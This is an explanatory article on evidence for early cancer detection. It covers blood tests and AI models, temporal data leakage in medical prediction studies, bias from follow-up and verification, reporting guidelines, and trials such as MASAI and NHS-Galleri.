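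Combining markers has not helped much either. *Ovarian cancer screening* reports that a panel including 28 of the most promising markers did no better than CA125 alone on samples taken in the 12 months before diagnosis.

None of these bands shows how advanced the cancer was when the woman gave blood. *Can ovarian cancer screening work?*, a reanalysis of a large British screening trial, estimated that the most common serious form is detectable for an average of 0.29 years at an early stage, then 1.5 years at a late stage. If that is right, many of the tumours detectable by a blood test a year before diagnosis would already be at a late stage. The estimate comes from a model that put the sensitivity of the trial's blood-based screening at 100%, and the researchers could not calculate reliable confidence intervals for it. A second analysis, which allowed for lower sensitivity, gave a similar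 early-stage duration of 0.34 years.

### A multi-cancer test on American Cancer Society samples

Multi-cancer tests look for signs of many cancers in one blood sample, usually in fragments of DNA that tumours release. The titles of some studies suggest earlier detection than a breakdown by time might support. *Non-invasive early detection of cancer four years before conventional diagnosis* (2020) tested plasma from 605 people, of whom 191 developed cancer within four years, so four years was the longest interval between sample and diagnosis. *Detection of cancers three years prior to diagnosis using plasma cell-free DNA* found tumour DNA in eight of 26 people with cancer, or 31% (confidence interval 17% to 50%), and all eight were diagnosed within four months of that sample. The three years in the title refers to older samples from people who had tested positive, and most of those samples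 also contained tumour DNA. To estimate sensitivity at three years, the researchers would also have needed older samples from the 18 people with cancer who had tested negative.

A much larger study, *Early cancer detection in a large American Cancer Society cohort study* (Patel et al., 2026), shows the full decline in accuracy. It tested plasma from volunteers who had given blood when they joined the cohort between 2006 and 2013, looking for cancer-related patterns of methylation, chemical tags on DNA. Patel and colleagues selected 1,383 people who developed cancer within three years and 1,371 who did not. The test found no cancer signal in anyone in the second group.

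| Time from blood sample to diagnosis | All cancers | Cancers that later proved fatal | Other cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15.2% | 55.1% | 10.2% |
| 2 years | 6.0% | 21.6% | 4.1% |
| 3 years | 2.3% | 5.1% | 1.8% |

For all cancers together, the detection rate fell to about 39% of its previous value from the first year to the second, and to about 38% from the second to the third. Exponential sojourn times with a mean of a little over a year would produce this constant proportional decline. If the first row covers the whole year before diagnosis, the curve implies a sensitivity of about 25% at diagnosis. The test therefore misses most cancers even just before diagnosis, but it finds more than half of the fatal ones in the last year. Between the second and third years, detection fell faster for fatal cancers than for the others, although the 5.1% may be based on only a few people.

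The detected cancers gave a signal an average of 323 days before diagnosis, and 40% of the detections came more than a year ahead. Patel and colleagues call this an average lead time of about one year and conclude that it supports annual screening. Strictly, 323 days is a time to diagnosis rather than a lead time. With samples spread evenly over three years, a test that flagged them at random would have averaged 548 days. If detection declined exponentially with the mean given above, the average would be about 320 days. The observed average is close to this second figure, which supports a detectable phase of around a year.

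The first row of the table supports annual testing more strongly. People who are tested every year will have had their last test within the year before any diagnosis. If the rates hold in other groups, annual testing should therefore find at least about 15% of all cancers before ordinary care does, and about 55% of those that would be fatal.

The detection rates may not hold for the people the test is meant for, who are aged 50 to 79. Patel's (2023) slides on the same cohort, *Methylated DNA Biomarkers and Incident Cancer in the American Cancer Society*, describe healthy volunteers aged 30 to 65. About three-quarters were women, and most had never smoked. Their plasma had been frozen for 9 to 15 years, and the tubes and preparation differed from those the test normally uses. Degraded samples could have lowered the detection rates, so the test might do better on fresh blood.

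The slides also argue that overdiagnosis is unlikely because the test detects fatal cancers so well. This is somewhat reassuring, but the published rates imply that about 60% of the cancers detected in the year before diagnosis were not fatal. More importantly, any undiagnosed harmless cancers would be among the controls. No signals were found in the controls, which is good evidence, but the confidence interval still allows a rate of 0.3%. In 100,000 such volunteers, about 1,100 would develop cancer within three years, and the test would detect roughly 80 of them from a single sample. A rate of 0.3% would add nearly 300 positive results, and the study cannot rule out that many or show how many would be harmless cancers.

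## Dating the data and following up the patients

Every gap or band in these studies is the time between the date of the data and the date of the diagnosis. Hospital records usually contain several possible dates for each, and the choice can change a result even if the model stays the same. Controls raise a related problem, because a person counts as free of the disease only for as long as they were followed up.

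### Choosing the diagnosis date

Suppose a routine blood test on 1 February 2025 showed that the 68-year-old woman had raised blood sugar. A study could count back from any of the dates below.

| Event | Date in 2025 | Time since the blood test | A three-month window removes data from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her doctor first notes that cancer is possible and requests an urgent scan | 1 April | 2 months | 1 January |
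| A specialist takes the biopsy | 27 May | almost 4 months | 27 February |
| The pathologist confirms the cancer | 1 June | 4 months | 1 March |
| The cancer registry's diagnosis date, in this example the start of treatment | 1 July | 5 months | 1 April |

Counting from the pathologist's report instead of the first suspicion turns a two-month gap into a four-month one. A three-month minimum would exclude the blood test if the gap were counted from the first suspicion, but not if it were counted from the report. Using the registry's late date would also leave the March notes about her pain and jaundice in the data. A later diagnosis date therefore makes the model appear to flag disease earlier and gives it more data from the work-up.

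The most logical date to count back from is the date when disease was first suspected, but it is often missing from the record. The date of the pathologist's diagnosis is easier to find and to compare between hospitals. If a registry gives only the month of diagnosis, researchers have to fill in the day, which can introduce an error of up to 30 days, or about a third of a three-month window. It is safest to repeat the analysis with two dates and report both results.

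Li and colleagues describe their diagnosis date in two ways. In one place, they count their 3 to 36 months back from the "first clinical diagnosis by radiologists", and in another from the "index PDAC diagnosis" of patients with biopsy-confirmed cancer. The two dates may be the same for most patients. But if a biopsy came a month after the radiologist's report, a scan taken three months before the biopsy was only two months before the report.

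### When information reaches the record

The data need dates too, and a single test can have four that matter.

| Date | Use in the study |
|---|---|
| Test ordered | The model may use the order from this date, which may also mark the first suspicion |
| Test performed or sample taken | Shows when the patient was in the condition that the result describes |
| Result reported | The model may use the result from this date |
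| Entry made in the record | The model may use a note, observation or code from this date |

Albu and colleagues recommend using the result date for a model's inputs and the collection date to work out when the disease occurred. If a patient gave blood on 27 February and the laboratory reported the result on 4 March, a model with an index date of 1 March could use the fact that the test was ordered, but not its result.

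Staff often enter observations late. In an example from Albu and colleagues, a nurse records an observation at 10:13 and gives its time as 8:20. If a large share of the times in a file fall exactly on the hour, the software may have filled in scheduled times. A delay of about two hours could matter for sepsis but hardly for cancer, where the dangerous delays are the days or weeks typical of billing codes.

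Diagnosis codes often have no date of their own. Coders usually assign them after the patient has gone home and attach them to the whole hospital stay. Suppose a man enters hospital with jaundice on 2 May, has a biopsy on 15 May and leaves on 20 May, and a coder adds the code for pancreatic cancer in June. If the exported data give every code the date of admission, the diagnosis appears in his file 13 days before the biopsy. Albu and colleagues suggest a more cautious approach, which is to date such codes to the end of the stay. For this man, that would still be too early, because the coder didn't add the code until June.

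Procedure codes can mislead in the same way, since staff may add or revise them after discharge but date them to the procedure. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes software for finding such errors and warns that a billing code, procedure or drug may result from the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict.

Problem lists, doctors' running summaries of a patient's conditions, are even harder to date. In June, a doctor might enter "pancreatic cancer" with an estimated onset in January, or overwrite a March entry for "abdominal pain" with the new diagnosis. If the system keeps the March date with the new wording, the cancer appears to have been recorded in March. Albu and colleagues note that most systems do not keep a full history of changes, and that researchers rarely receive the history even when it exists. Without that history, the safest choice is to leave the problem list out.

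Later information can also determine who enters the study. If researchers test a model only on patients whose discharge codes show a digestive disease, no hospital could have identified that group on the index date. Albu and colleagues recommend selecting patients using information already on file when the model would first have run, such as the reason for admission.

### Cutting the records before computing anything

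Even with correct dates, researchers can let later information into a model's input if they prepare the data in the wrong order. A model usually receives features, which are quantities computed from the raw record, such as the number of visits or the latest weight.

Suppose the woman saw a doctor 21 times between 2020 and 1 March 2025, and 13 more times before her diagnosis on 1 June. A researcher who counts the visits first and then deletes the rows after 1 March gives the model a total of 34. None of the remaining rows is later than the index date, but the total still includes the 13 visits from the work-up. Averages, highest values, trends and flags such as "has ever taken insulin" can include later data in the same way.

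The remedy is to remove everything dated after the index date from every table before combining tables or computing anything. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (Lê, Abel and Laforge, 2026) sets this out as a formal protocol for predicting which students will fail a course. Its software also records the latest date in the data behind each group of features, and stops if that date falls after the cut-off.

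Their data showed when a student submitted an assignment but not when the grade came out, just as a hospital file may show when a nurse drew blood but not when the result arrived. Their protocol excludes information like this unless the researchers state an assumption about when it became available. They assumed that a score was visible as soon as the student submitted the work, which probably lets some grades into the data too early.

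Using different patients for training and testing does not prevent this kind of error. Korkmaz showed this with made-up data on 40 people, each measured three times. With each person's measurements kept on one side of the split, the AUC was 0.54. Adding one feature computed from the outcomes raised it to 0.92 with the same split. That feature leaked the outcome directly rather than through its timing, but splitting by patient would also fail to catch a total that includes later visits.

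### The OncoTraj audit

In *OncoTraj*, Sarkar and Thakur (2026) describe finding such an error in their own work. OncoTraj is a public benchmark covering 813 people with a type of lung cancer who took the drug osimertinib as their first targeted treatment. It tests whether a model can predict when the cancer will start to grow again, so it concerns the course of a known disease rather than its first diagnosis. The model was supposed to use only what was known when treatment began.

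An early version of Sarkar and Thakur's model reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94, which made them suspicious. Two of the features measured how much of the tumour's DNA carried a mutation in the patient's most recent sample, and how fast that share was changing. For some patients, that sample was taken long after treatment began, close to when the cancer grew again. When Sarkar and Thakur removed all data recorded after the start of treatment, the AUC fell to chance.

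The fall shows that the high score depended on later samples, but it doesn't prove that the earlier data were worthless. The model had to predict whether the cancer would ever grow again, and Sarkar and Thakur point out that it does in nearly every patient, so there was almost nothing to predict. When they asked instead whether it would grow again within 12 months, the AUC was 0.716, though part of that score came from another problem with dates.

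The 107 patients from one source had no individual dates of progression. Sarkar and Thakur gave them all the same date, about 19 months after the start of treatment, so they all counted as free of progression at 12 months. A model could therefore classify all 107 correctly from their source alone, without using any medical information. An invented date can inflate accuracy in this way, just as a late record can. Removing the source from the inputs lowered the AUC to 0.680. Using only patients from the largest source lowered it to 0.596, with a confidence interval of 0.478 to 0.714, which includes the 0.5 expected by chance.

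### A deletion test for leakage

Sarkar and Thakur now run an automatic test that any study of dated records could use:

1. Build the features for every patient with the usual code, which is supposed to ignore anything after the index date.
2. Copy the original tables and delete every row dated after each patient's index date.
3. Build the features again from the shortened tables with the same code.
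4. Compare the two sets of features, which should be identical.

For the woman in the example, the visit count would be 34 the first time and 21 the second, so the test would fail. Albu and colleagues recommend an equivalent check for models that make repeated predictions during a hospital stay. Researchers process the data from the complete stay once, then again in steps, as though they were still arriving, and confirm that the results match.

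The test checks the program code but not the dates. The man's cancer code, dated to his admission, would remain after the deletion in step 2 and appear in both sets of features. The test also wouldn't reveal that researchers had used later information to choose the patients. Other checks can find some of these errors. Albu and colleagues suggest reading a random sample of files to see whether events occur in a sensible order, and examining which features most affect a trial model's predictions. A surprisingly strong feature is often worth tracing to its source. A hospital that keeps dated backups could also compare what its system contained on 1 March with what a later export shows for that date.

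### The review of kidney-disease models

Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, looked for leakage in 19 published studies and found no temporal leakage in any of them. But most of the datasets didn't record the order of each person's measurements and diagnosis, so the review couldn't have found temporal leakage in them. Such data can't show that a model detects kidney disease early, either. The review also counted temporal leakage only when a feature came after the diagnosis, so it would not have counted a test ordered the day before.

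Hossain and colleagues found circular reasoning. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease partly from creatinine in the blood and albumin in the urine, and many of the models received those same measurements as inputs. The 14 studies that scored high for this problem averaged 95.5% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for the five that scored low. Hossain and colleagues call these five "leakage-free" in their abstract, although one of them used a diagnostic measurement.

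The 15-point gap probably overstates the effect of including the diagnostic measurements. Eight of the 14 high-scoring studies, and none of the low-scoring ones, used data from the same 400 people, in whom the disease may simply be easy to recognise. Hossain and colleagues trained four models with and without these measurements. Leaving them out lowered accuracy by 1 to 8 points, and the models were still right for 92.5% to 97.5% of people.

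### Following controls to the window's outer edge

If a study accepts scans from up to 36 months before diagnosis, its controls need at least 36 months of follow-up. Otherwise the same person could be a patient or a control, depending on when the researchers stopped following them. Someone who has a scan in January 2020 and a cancer diagnosis in July 2022 is a patient diagnosed 30 months after the scan. If follow-up ends in January 2022, that person is a control, and a correct flag on the scan counts as a false alarm.

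The ePAI study has this mismatch. Its prediagnostic scans date from up to 36 months before diagnosis, but Li and colleagues describe a two-year follow-up for the controls, and "at least 2 years" for those in the comparison with radiologists. REDMOD's controls had stayed free of the cancer for up to three years, which matches how long before diagnosis its oldest scans were taken.

The missing third year of follow-up probably has a negligible effect on ePAI's specificity. At the yearly rate of 0.04% that Chari and colleagues give for Americans over 50, about 1.6 of the 4,019 controls would be diagnosed during that year. ePAI wrongly flagged about 480 controls, so reclassifying one or two would barely change the figure. In a high-risk group or for a more common disease, many more controls could be diagnosed in that year.

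Short follow-up affects predictive value more than specificity. In the earlier example of 100,000 people over 50, the health-record model flagged 12,560 people, of whom 75 were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer within three years. If the diagnoses were spread evenly over that period and follow-up stopped after two years, only 50 of the 75 would have been recorded. The predictive value would fall from 0.6% to 0.4%, while specificity would stay at 87.5%. The model would look worse on this measure because some early detections would be counted as false positives.

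Three years of follow-up would not reveal every hidden cancer, because some may be detectable more than three years before diagnosis. Following the flagged controls for longer would show whether some of the false alarms were very early detections.

### Deaths and lost patients

Requiring long follow-up, say three years, creates its own bias because it excludes people who die or move away sooner. Those who die often have the scans and records that look most abnormal. Suppose a model flags 90 of the 900 controls who complete follow-up, and 30 of another 100 who die of other causes first. Its specificity is 90% without the second group and 88% with it, and a hospital would have to use the model on both groups.

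Some of the people who died may also have had the disease without anyone finding it. Autopsies could settle this but are uncommon, so researchers have to choose how to count these deaths. If they want to know how many people will be diagnosed within three years, they count someone who dies of a heart attack in the second year as not diagnosed. They can instead count that person only up to the date of death, as though follow-up had ended then. This usually assumes that people who died would otherwise have had the same risk of the disease as those who lived, which is doubtful when, for example, smoking causes both the disease and the deaths.

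People who leave a health system can be diagnosed elsewhere without the researchers' knowledge. Treating them as healthy hides some cases, and dropping them distorts the proportion of cases, because people diagnosed before leaving stay in the study. Sarkar and Thakur dropped 53 of their 813 patients because follow-up ended before 12 months without progression. Among the rest, the cancer had progressed in 45%. The figure for all 813 would be about 42% if the cancer had progressed in none of the 53 and about 49% if it had progressed in all of them, so the loss matters little here. Researchers can calculate the same two extremes for sensitivity and specificity to see how much the loss matters. When the range is wide, they can give more weight to people who stayed in the study and resemble those who left, although this works only if the records capture why people left.

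### When flagged people get more tests

Follow-up can also be unequal because flagged patients get more tests. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people have cancer, and a model flags 60 of them along with 990 healthy people. Doctors scan everyone flagged and find all 60 cancers. Of the 40 cancers the model missed, 20 cause symptoms before the study ends and the other 20 stay hidden. The study records 80 cancers, 60 of them flagged, so its measured sensitivity is 75% when the true figure is 60%.

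The distortion is worse if researchers analyse only the people who had a scan. If doctors scan everyone with a flag and a random tenth of the others, the scanned group contains 64 people with cancer, of whom the model flagged 60. Sensitivity appears to be 94%. The group also contains 990 healthy people with a flag and only 891 without, so specificity appears to be 47% instead of 90%. Because the researchers know that doctors scanned one in ten of the unflagged people, they can recover the true figures by counting each unflagged person in the scanned group ten times.

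Retrospective studies are less prone to this error, known as verification bias, because no doctor saw the flag and acted on it. But a weaker form remains, because doctors respond to many of the same clues as the model. For example, people with certain pancreatic cysts have regular scans. A model that flags these people will seem to find cancer well, partly because doctors look harder for it in them. Doctors will also find some harmless tumours that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and the study will count flags on those patients as successes.

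A prospective study can reduce the bias by hiding the scores from doctors, as Dutta and colleagues did for sepsis, or by giving the same tests to a random sample of people the model did not flag. For a disease as rare as pancreatic cancer, that sample would have to be very large to contain even a few missed cases. Waiting for missed cancers to cause symptoms is more practical, but it takes years and would not reveal cancers that never cause symptoms.

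### What the guidelines ask about timing

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides one of several checklists for studies of medical AI. It has 27 items and covers studies that develop or test prediction models. Five of its items or sub-items deal directly with dates and follow-up.

| Item | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| 5b | "the dates of the collected participant data", including the end of follow-up where it applies |
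| 8a | The outcome "and the time horizon", including how and when they assessed it |
| 9b | All the model's inputs, "including how and when they were measured" |
| 20a | The number of people with and without the outcome, with "a summary of the follow-up time" where it applies |
| 20b | Each data source's characteristics, including "the key dates" and the follow-up time |

Researchers who followed these items would give readers much of what they need to judge a study's timing. But TRIPOD+AI requires no minimum lead time, so researchers could use data from the day before diagnosis and still comply if they reported this. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist covers reporting and does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. Item 9b also covers when researchers measured an input, not when the result became available, so they could comply without mentioning that staff had entered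 the study's codes weeks late.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging whether a study's results are likely to be biased, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Its glossary defines data leakage as development data getting into the evaluation, which is a different error from using information recorded after the index date. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that applied the tool, it also examines the inputs' "availability at the time of intended use" and the timing of the outcome. Availability is a weaker condition than a minimum lead time, because a note about jaundice from the day before diagnosis would count as available even if the doctor already suspected cancer.

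*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) describes STARD-AI as a "minimum set of criteria" for reporting such studies. It has 40 items, 14 of them new for AI, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study plan that follows it. Under item 3, researchers report the test's intended use and "its integration into an existing or new workflow", which should tell readers whether the model would run before or after a doctor suspects disease. Like TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI covers what researchers should disclose but doesn't set how long before diagnosis their data must end.

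A general guideline could hardly set one minimum gap for both sepsis and pancreatic cancer, but it could ask researchers to state the shortest gap they allowed, the event they counted it from, and whether their dates show when something happened or when it was recorded.

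## Whether an earlier flag helps patients

A retrospective study measures time to diagnosis, not lead time, even if its dates are correct and its follow-up is complete. For a flag to help a patient, someone has to act on it, a further test has to confirm the disease, and earlier treatment has to work better than later treatment. The benefit also has to justify the harm from false alarms.

### How a year's warning becomes a four-month lead

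Suppose software scores the 68-year-old woman's health record and flags her on 1 June 2024, exactly a year before the pathologist confirmed her pancreatic cancer.

| Date | Event | Time left until the usual diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2024 | The software flags her record | 12 months |
| 1 July | A doctor reads the flag and refers her for a scan | 11 months |
| 1 September | The scan shows no mass, so there is nothing to biopsy | 9 months |
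| 1 January 2025 | A repeat scan shows a small mass | 5 months |
| 1 February | A biopsy confirms the cancer | 4 months |

A retrospective study would report a 12-month lead for the model, but the actual lead time is four months. Four of the eight lost months were spent waiting for the tumour to become visible. Quicker staff could not have shortened that wait, but a more sensitive follow-up test might have.

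The lead time could even have been negative if the clear September scan had reassured everyone and led her to ignore the pain that began in March. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research, a non-profit, has raised a similar worry about clear results from a cancer blood test, according to ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026).

Follow-up tests sometimes miss a cancer that a flag correctly indicated. NHS-Galleri is a randomised trial in England of Galleri, a blood test for many cancers that uses machine learning to recognise methylation patterns. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports that 303 people had a positive first test but no new cancer diagnosis within a year. Over the next two rounds of testing, 54 of them were diagnosed with cancer, 44 at a site the first test had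 predicted. At the average rate among participants, only about nine of the 303 would have been diagnosed in that time. Most of the 54 probably already had the cancer when doctors first investigated, but it was too small to find or was overlooked. The trial did not systematically record when each investigation ended, so it cannot show how long a typical patient waited between flag and diagnosis.

An earlier diagnosis then has to change the outcome of treatment. Suppose a model correctly flags 100 patients a year ahead, doctors act on 80 of the flags, and half of those 80 patients are diagnosed four months sooner. Based on the figures from Chari and colleagues, surgeons could then remove about 20 of the 40 tumours instead of six. If surgery cures one in five of the extra 14 patients, about three people survive who would otherwise have died of the cancer. Some of the others may live longer after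 surgery, but many only learn of their disease sooner.

The harm from false alarms has to be weighed against those three lives. At the 0.6% predictive value of the health-record model described earlier, 100 correct flags come with about 16,600 false ones. If one false alarm in ten leads to an invasive test, and one invasive test in a hundred causes a serious complication, about 17 people would have a serious complication. Among people with newly raised blood sugar, the same model's predictive value would be about 3%, so 100 correct flags would come with about 3,200 false alarms and three serious complications. The rates of action, cure and complications are invented, but they show why a model could be hard to justify for everyone over 50 and still be worth using in a high-risk group.

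### Silent running, deployment and randomised trials

Prospective studies differ in how many of these steps they test. In silent running, a hospital runs the model on live data but hides the output from doctors, as Dutta and colleagues did for sepsis. Researchers learn whether the data arrive in time for the model to use them, and how many people the model would flag at the real prevalence of the disease. Because no patient's care changes, they can measure the time from flag to diagnosis but not whether the flag helps patients. If doctors might be able to cure the disease, researchers also have to decide how long they can justify hiding the flags.

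In a single-arm deployment, doctors see the model's flags and act on them, so the study can also measure how often staff follow up, how many investigations confirm disease, how long those investigations take and what harm they cause. But it has no comparison group without the model, so it can't show when the same cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed.

Some deployments include a partial comparison of screening with and without AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which AI read mammograms alside two radiologists who could not see its results. A mammogram that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design identifies the cancers that only the AI flagged, but it does not show whether finding them helped the women. *Nationwide real-world implementation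 of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* is an observational study at 12 sites in the German programme, where radiologists chose whether to use AI. Routine use can provide data on many women, but without random assignment, the women or the radiologists in the AI group may differ from the rest in ways that affect how many cancers are found.

A randomised trial provides the missing comparison, and two studies of the Galleri test show how much that can matter. PATHFINDER 2, run in North America, had no control group. Of the people with a positive result, 60.3% had cancer, and the test detected 39.3% of the cancers diagnosed within 12 months. In the first round of NHS-Galleri, a randomised trial, the figures were 58.0% and 37.2%. These results are similar, but only NHS-Galleri could measure whether testing reduced the number of late-stage cancers, and it showed no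 reduction.

### What each outcome can hide

A randomised trial can still mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. The table compares five that trials of early detection use.

| Outcome | Lead time | Length bias | Overdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | Raises the number at first | Slow cancers make up most of the extra ones | Raises the number permanently |
| Share diagnosed at an early stage | Can raise it without prolonging any life | Raises it | Raises it |
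| Late-stage cancers among everyone randomised | Can raise the number during short follow-up | Little effect, because the count includes fast cancers that the test misses | Little effect, because harmless cancers are seldom late-stage |
| Cancers that appear between screens | Lowers the number, whether or not treatment works better | Little effect, because the count includes the fast cancers | No effect, because harmless cancers do not cause symptoms |
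| Deaths from the disease among everyone randomised | No effect | No effect | No effect unless treatment does harm |

The share of cancers diagnosed early is the easiest measure to misread. If 50 of 100 cancers are diagnosed early and a test finds another 25 that are early and harmless, the early share rises from 50% to 60%, although the same 50 people have late-stage cancer. The number of late-stage cancers is a sounder measure because finding harmless cancers cannot reduce it.

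In regular screening, the number of cancers diagnosed between screens is a useful check. If it falls because of screening, then screening caught some cancers that would have surfaced before the next appointment. Those cancers were not overdiagnosed, and their lead time was real, though it may have been short. When AI searches scans taken for other reasons, there is no next appointment, so this outcome is not available.

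### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women in Sweden's screening programme to ordinary reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. The software sent mammograms with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two. It also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

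*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an early safety analysis of 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*), covering about 106,000 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Cancers that appeared between screens were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

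Sensitivity here means the share of all the women's cancers, including those found between screens, that screening found. It can therefore rise because fewer cancers appear between screens or because screening finds more. The published figures imply that screening found about 29% more cancers with AI. If the number between screens had not fallen, that increase alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%, so roughly two-thirds of the gain did not depend on the fall.

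The same figures imply about seven extra cancers found at screening for every one fewer found between screens. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screen. Ordinary screening might have found them two years later, or they might have been found later still, or never. The trial's results cannot yet show which of these would have happened. The ratio is also uncertain, because the drop in cancers found between screens may be due to chance.

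MASAI is still much stronger evidence than the archive studies. It shows that radiologists working with AI can read most mammograms once instead of twice without missing more cancers. That result would be valuable even if the extra detections saved no lives, because many screening programmes are short of radiologists. But the trial tested AI on mammograms as they came in, and it provides little evidence on whether a flag four or six years before a diagnosis would help.

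### NHS-Galleri

NHS-Galleri tests a more ambitious claim, that adding a yearly blood test to ordinary care will reduce late-stage cancer. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results. The trial enrolled people aged 50 to 77 and excluded anyone doctors were already investigating for suspected cancer. All participants gave blood at up to three annual visits. The researchers tested the samples from a randomly chosen half of the participants and stored the rest. Those who tested positive went to the National Health Service's usual urgent clinics for suspected cancer.

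The primary outcome was the rate of stage III and IV diagnoses for 12 types of cancer that together cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. Simulations before the trial had projected a fall of about 20%, but the rate was 3% higher in the tested group, with a confidence interval from 8% lower to 14% higher.

| | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| People randomised | 71,122 | 71,128 |
| Cancers of all types | 3,637 | 3,400 |
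| The 12 types: stage I or II | 647 | 559 |
| The 12 types: stage III | 360 | 287 |
| The 12 types: stage IV | 341 | 394 |

The share of these 12 cancers diagnosed at stage I or II rose from about 45% to 48%. That figure alone would have looked like success, even though the tested group had slightly more late-stage cancers. It had 73 more stage III cancers and only 53 fewer stage IV cancers, so a shift from stage IV to stage III cannot explain all the additional stage III cancers.

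To help explain what happened, the table gives the rate in the tested group divided by the rate in the control group for each round, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage III or IV | 1.19 (0.98–1.43) | 0.95 (0.77–1.17) | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) |
| Stage IV only | 0.91 (0.71–1.18) | 0.78 (0.57–1.06) | 0.74 (0.57–0.95) |

NHS-Galleri's *Did the test help find cancer early?* explains that a first test finds cancers that have been present for some time, including some already at a late stage. In the control group, many similar cancers would not be diagnosed until later. Lead time can therefore make a test look harmful at first, by raising the number of late-stage diagnoses in the tested group above the number in the control group.

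The results look better in the later rounds, which Sasieni and colleagues regard as closer to what an established programme would achieve. This is reasonable for the second round. If the test only moved diagnoses forward, the first test would have removed some cancers from the second year, but the second test would have added a similar number from later years, so the ratio would stay near 1. The third round is harder to interpret because its follow-up lasted a median of 17 months with no fourth test, so nothing replaced the diagnoses that the third test had brought forward from the final months. This may explain part of its lower ratio.

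In an NHS-Galleri announcement, Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, described a fall of more than 20% in stage IV cancers as clinically meaningful. That figure matches the fall in the second and third rounds. Over the whole trial, the fall was 14%, and its confidence interval just reached no difference. The trial's statistical plan did not allow a formal test of this result once the primary outcome had failed.

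How the patients were diagnosed is better evidence that the test found cancers earlier. Blood tests and ordinary screening found 1,173 cancers in the tested group, while ordinary screening found 290 in the control group. Cancers found in other ways, mostly through symptoms, numbered 2,464 in the tested group and 3,110 in the control group. That difference of 646 is about 73% of the 883 extra detections, so about that share would otherwise have surfaced later in the trial and had a real lead time. The tested group also had 21% fewer diagnoses after an emergency admission or visit.

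The other 237 cancers are the surplus in the tested group, though allowing only for chance, the true surplus could be anywhere from about 70 to 400. Sasieni and colleagues say they cannot yet distinguish early diagnoses from overdiagnosis, but they think overdiagnosis is unlikely because patients with positive tests in case-control studies survived about as long as other patients. But case-control studies leave out cancers that only the blood test would ever have found, which weakens this argument. Longer follow-up is a better check. If the surplus consists of early diagnoses, the number of cancers in the control group should gradually catch up.

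The trial also measured harm incompletely. About half of the 1,801 positive results were false alarms, a far lower share than a health-record model would produce for pancreatic cancer. Fewer than 1% of participants had a related adverse event, and none was serious. But most of the physical risk comes from the scans and biopsies that follow a referral, and after referral the researchers learned of complications only if a patient or doctor reported them.

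### AI-PACED

REDMOD, the model that flags normal-looking pancreases on CT, has so far been tested only retrospectively. Its developers call prospective validation in high-risk groups "a necessary step", according to The ASCO Post. Their trial, AI-PACED (Artificial Intelligence for Pancreatic Cancer Early Detection), began in March 2026. It is a feasibility study with a planned enrolment of 100, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *A Screening Program to Improve the Early Detection of Sporadic Pancreatic Cancer*.

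FindATrial's *Screening to improve early detection of pancreatic cancer in high-risk adults* describes a study of people aged 50 to 85 with recent-onset diabetes and a high ENDPAC score, which estimates the risk of pancreatic cancer from age and changes in weight and blood sugar. Participants have repeated CT scans with contrast dye and give blood at one Mayo Clinic site in Minnesota. They join groups with different combinations of scans, blood tests and record checks, according to Power's *Screening Program for Early Detection of Pancreatic Cancer*. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* lists the study's outcomes as detection performance, false positives and clinical outcomes.

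With only 100 people, the trial is too small to show whether REDMOD finds cancer early. At the 0.62% three-year risk that Chari and colleagues cite for people with newly raised blood sugar, the trial would include less than one case on average. Even if the ENDPAC score selected people at six times that risk, there would be about four cases, and if REDMOD flagged all four, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would still run from about 51% to 100%. The trial also cannot show whether REDMOD reduces deaths. It will be hard to tell how much the model contributed, because a radiologist might have found the same tumours on the repeated scans.

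We can learn more from the trial about false alarms. REDMOD wrongly flagged 19% of controls in its retrospective test, so about 19 of 100 participants might have a flag but no cancer. Because its results seldom changed between scans, many of these people would probably be flagged again at their next scan. Doctors will have to decide how often to rescan them and when to stop, and the trial can show what doctors do and how patients cope.

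Mayo Clinic also describes AI-PACED as combining AI with "routine imaging", but the registry listings describe scans scheduled for the trial. If the listings are right, AI-PACED tests surveillance of a high-risk group and would not show what happens when software flags a scan taken for another reason, such as a kidney stone. Those patients don't expect news about their pancreas and have no follow-up in place.

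A much larger study, the Early Detection Initiative, is evaluating a CT-based screening strategy for pancreatic cancer in 12,500 people, according to Mayo Clinic's *AI applied to prediagnostic CTs may help diagnose pancreatic cancer*. If its participants have the same 0.62% risk, about 78 would be diagnosed within three years. That is enough cases to compare stages at diagnosis, but probably not deaths.

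### The dispute over surrogate outcomes

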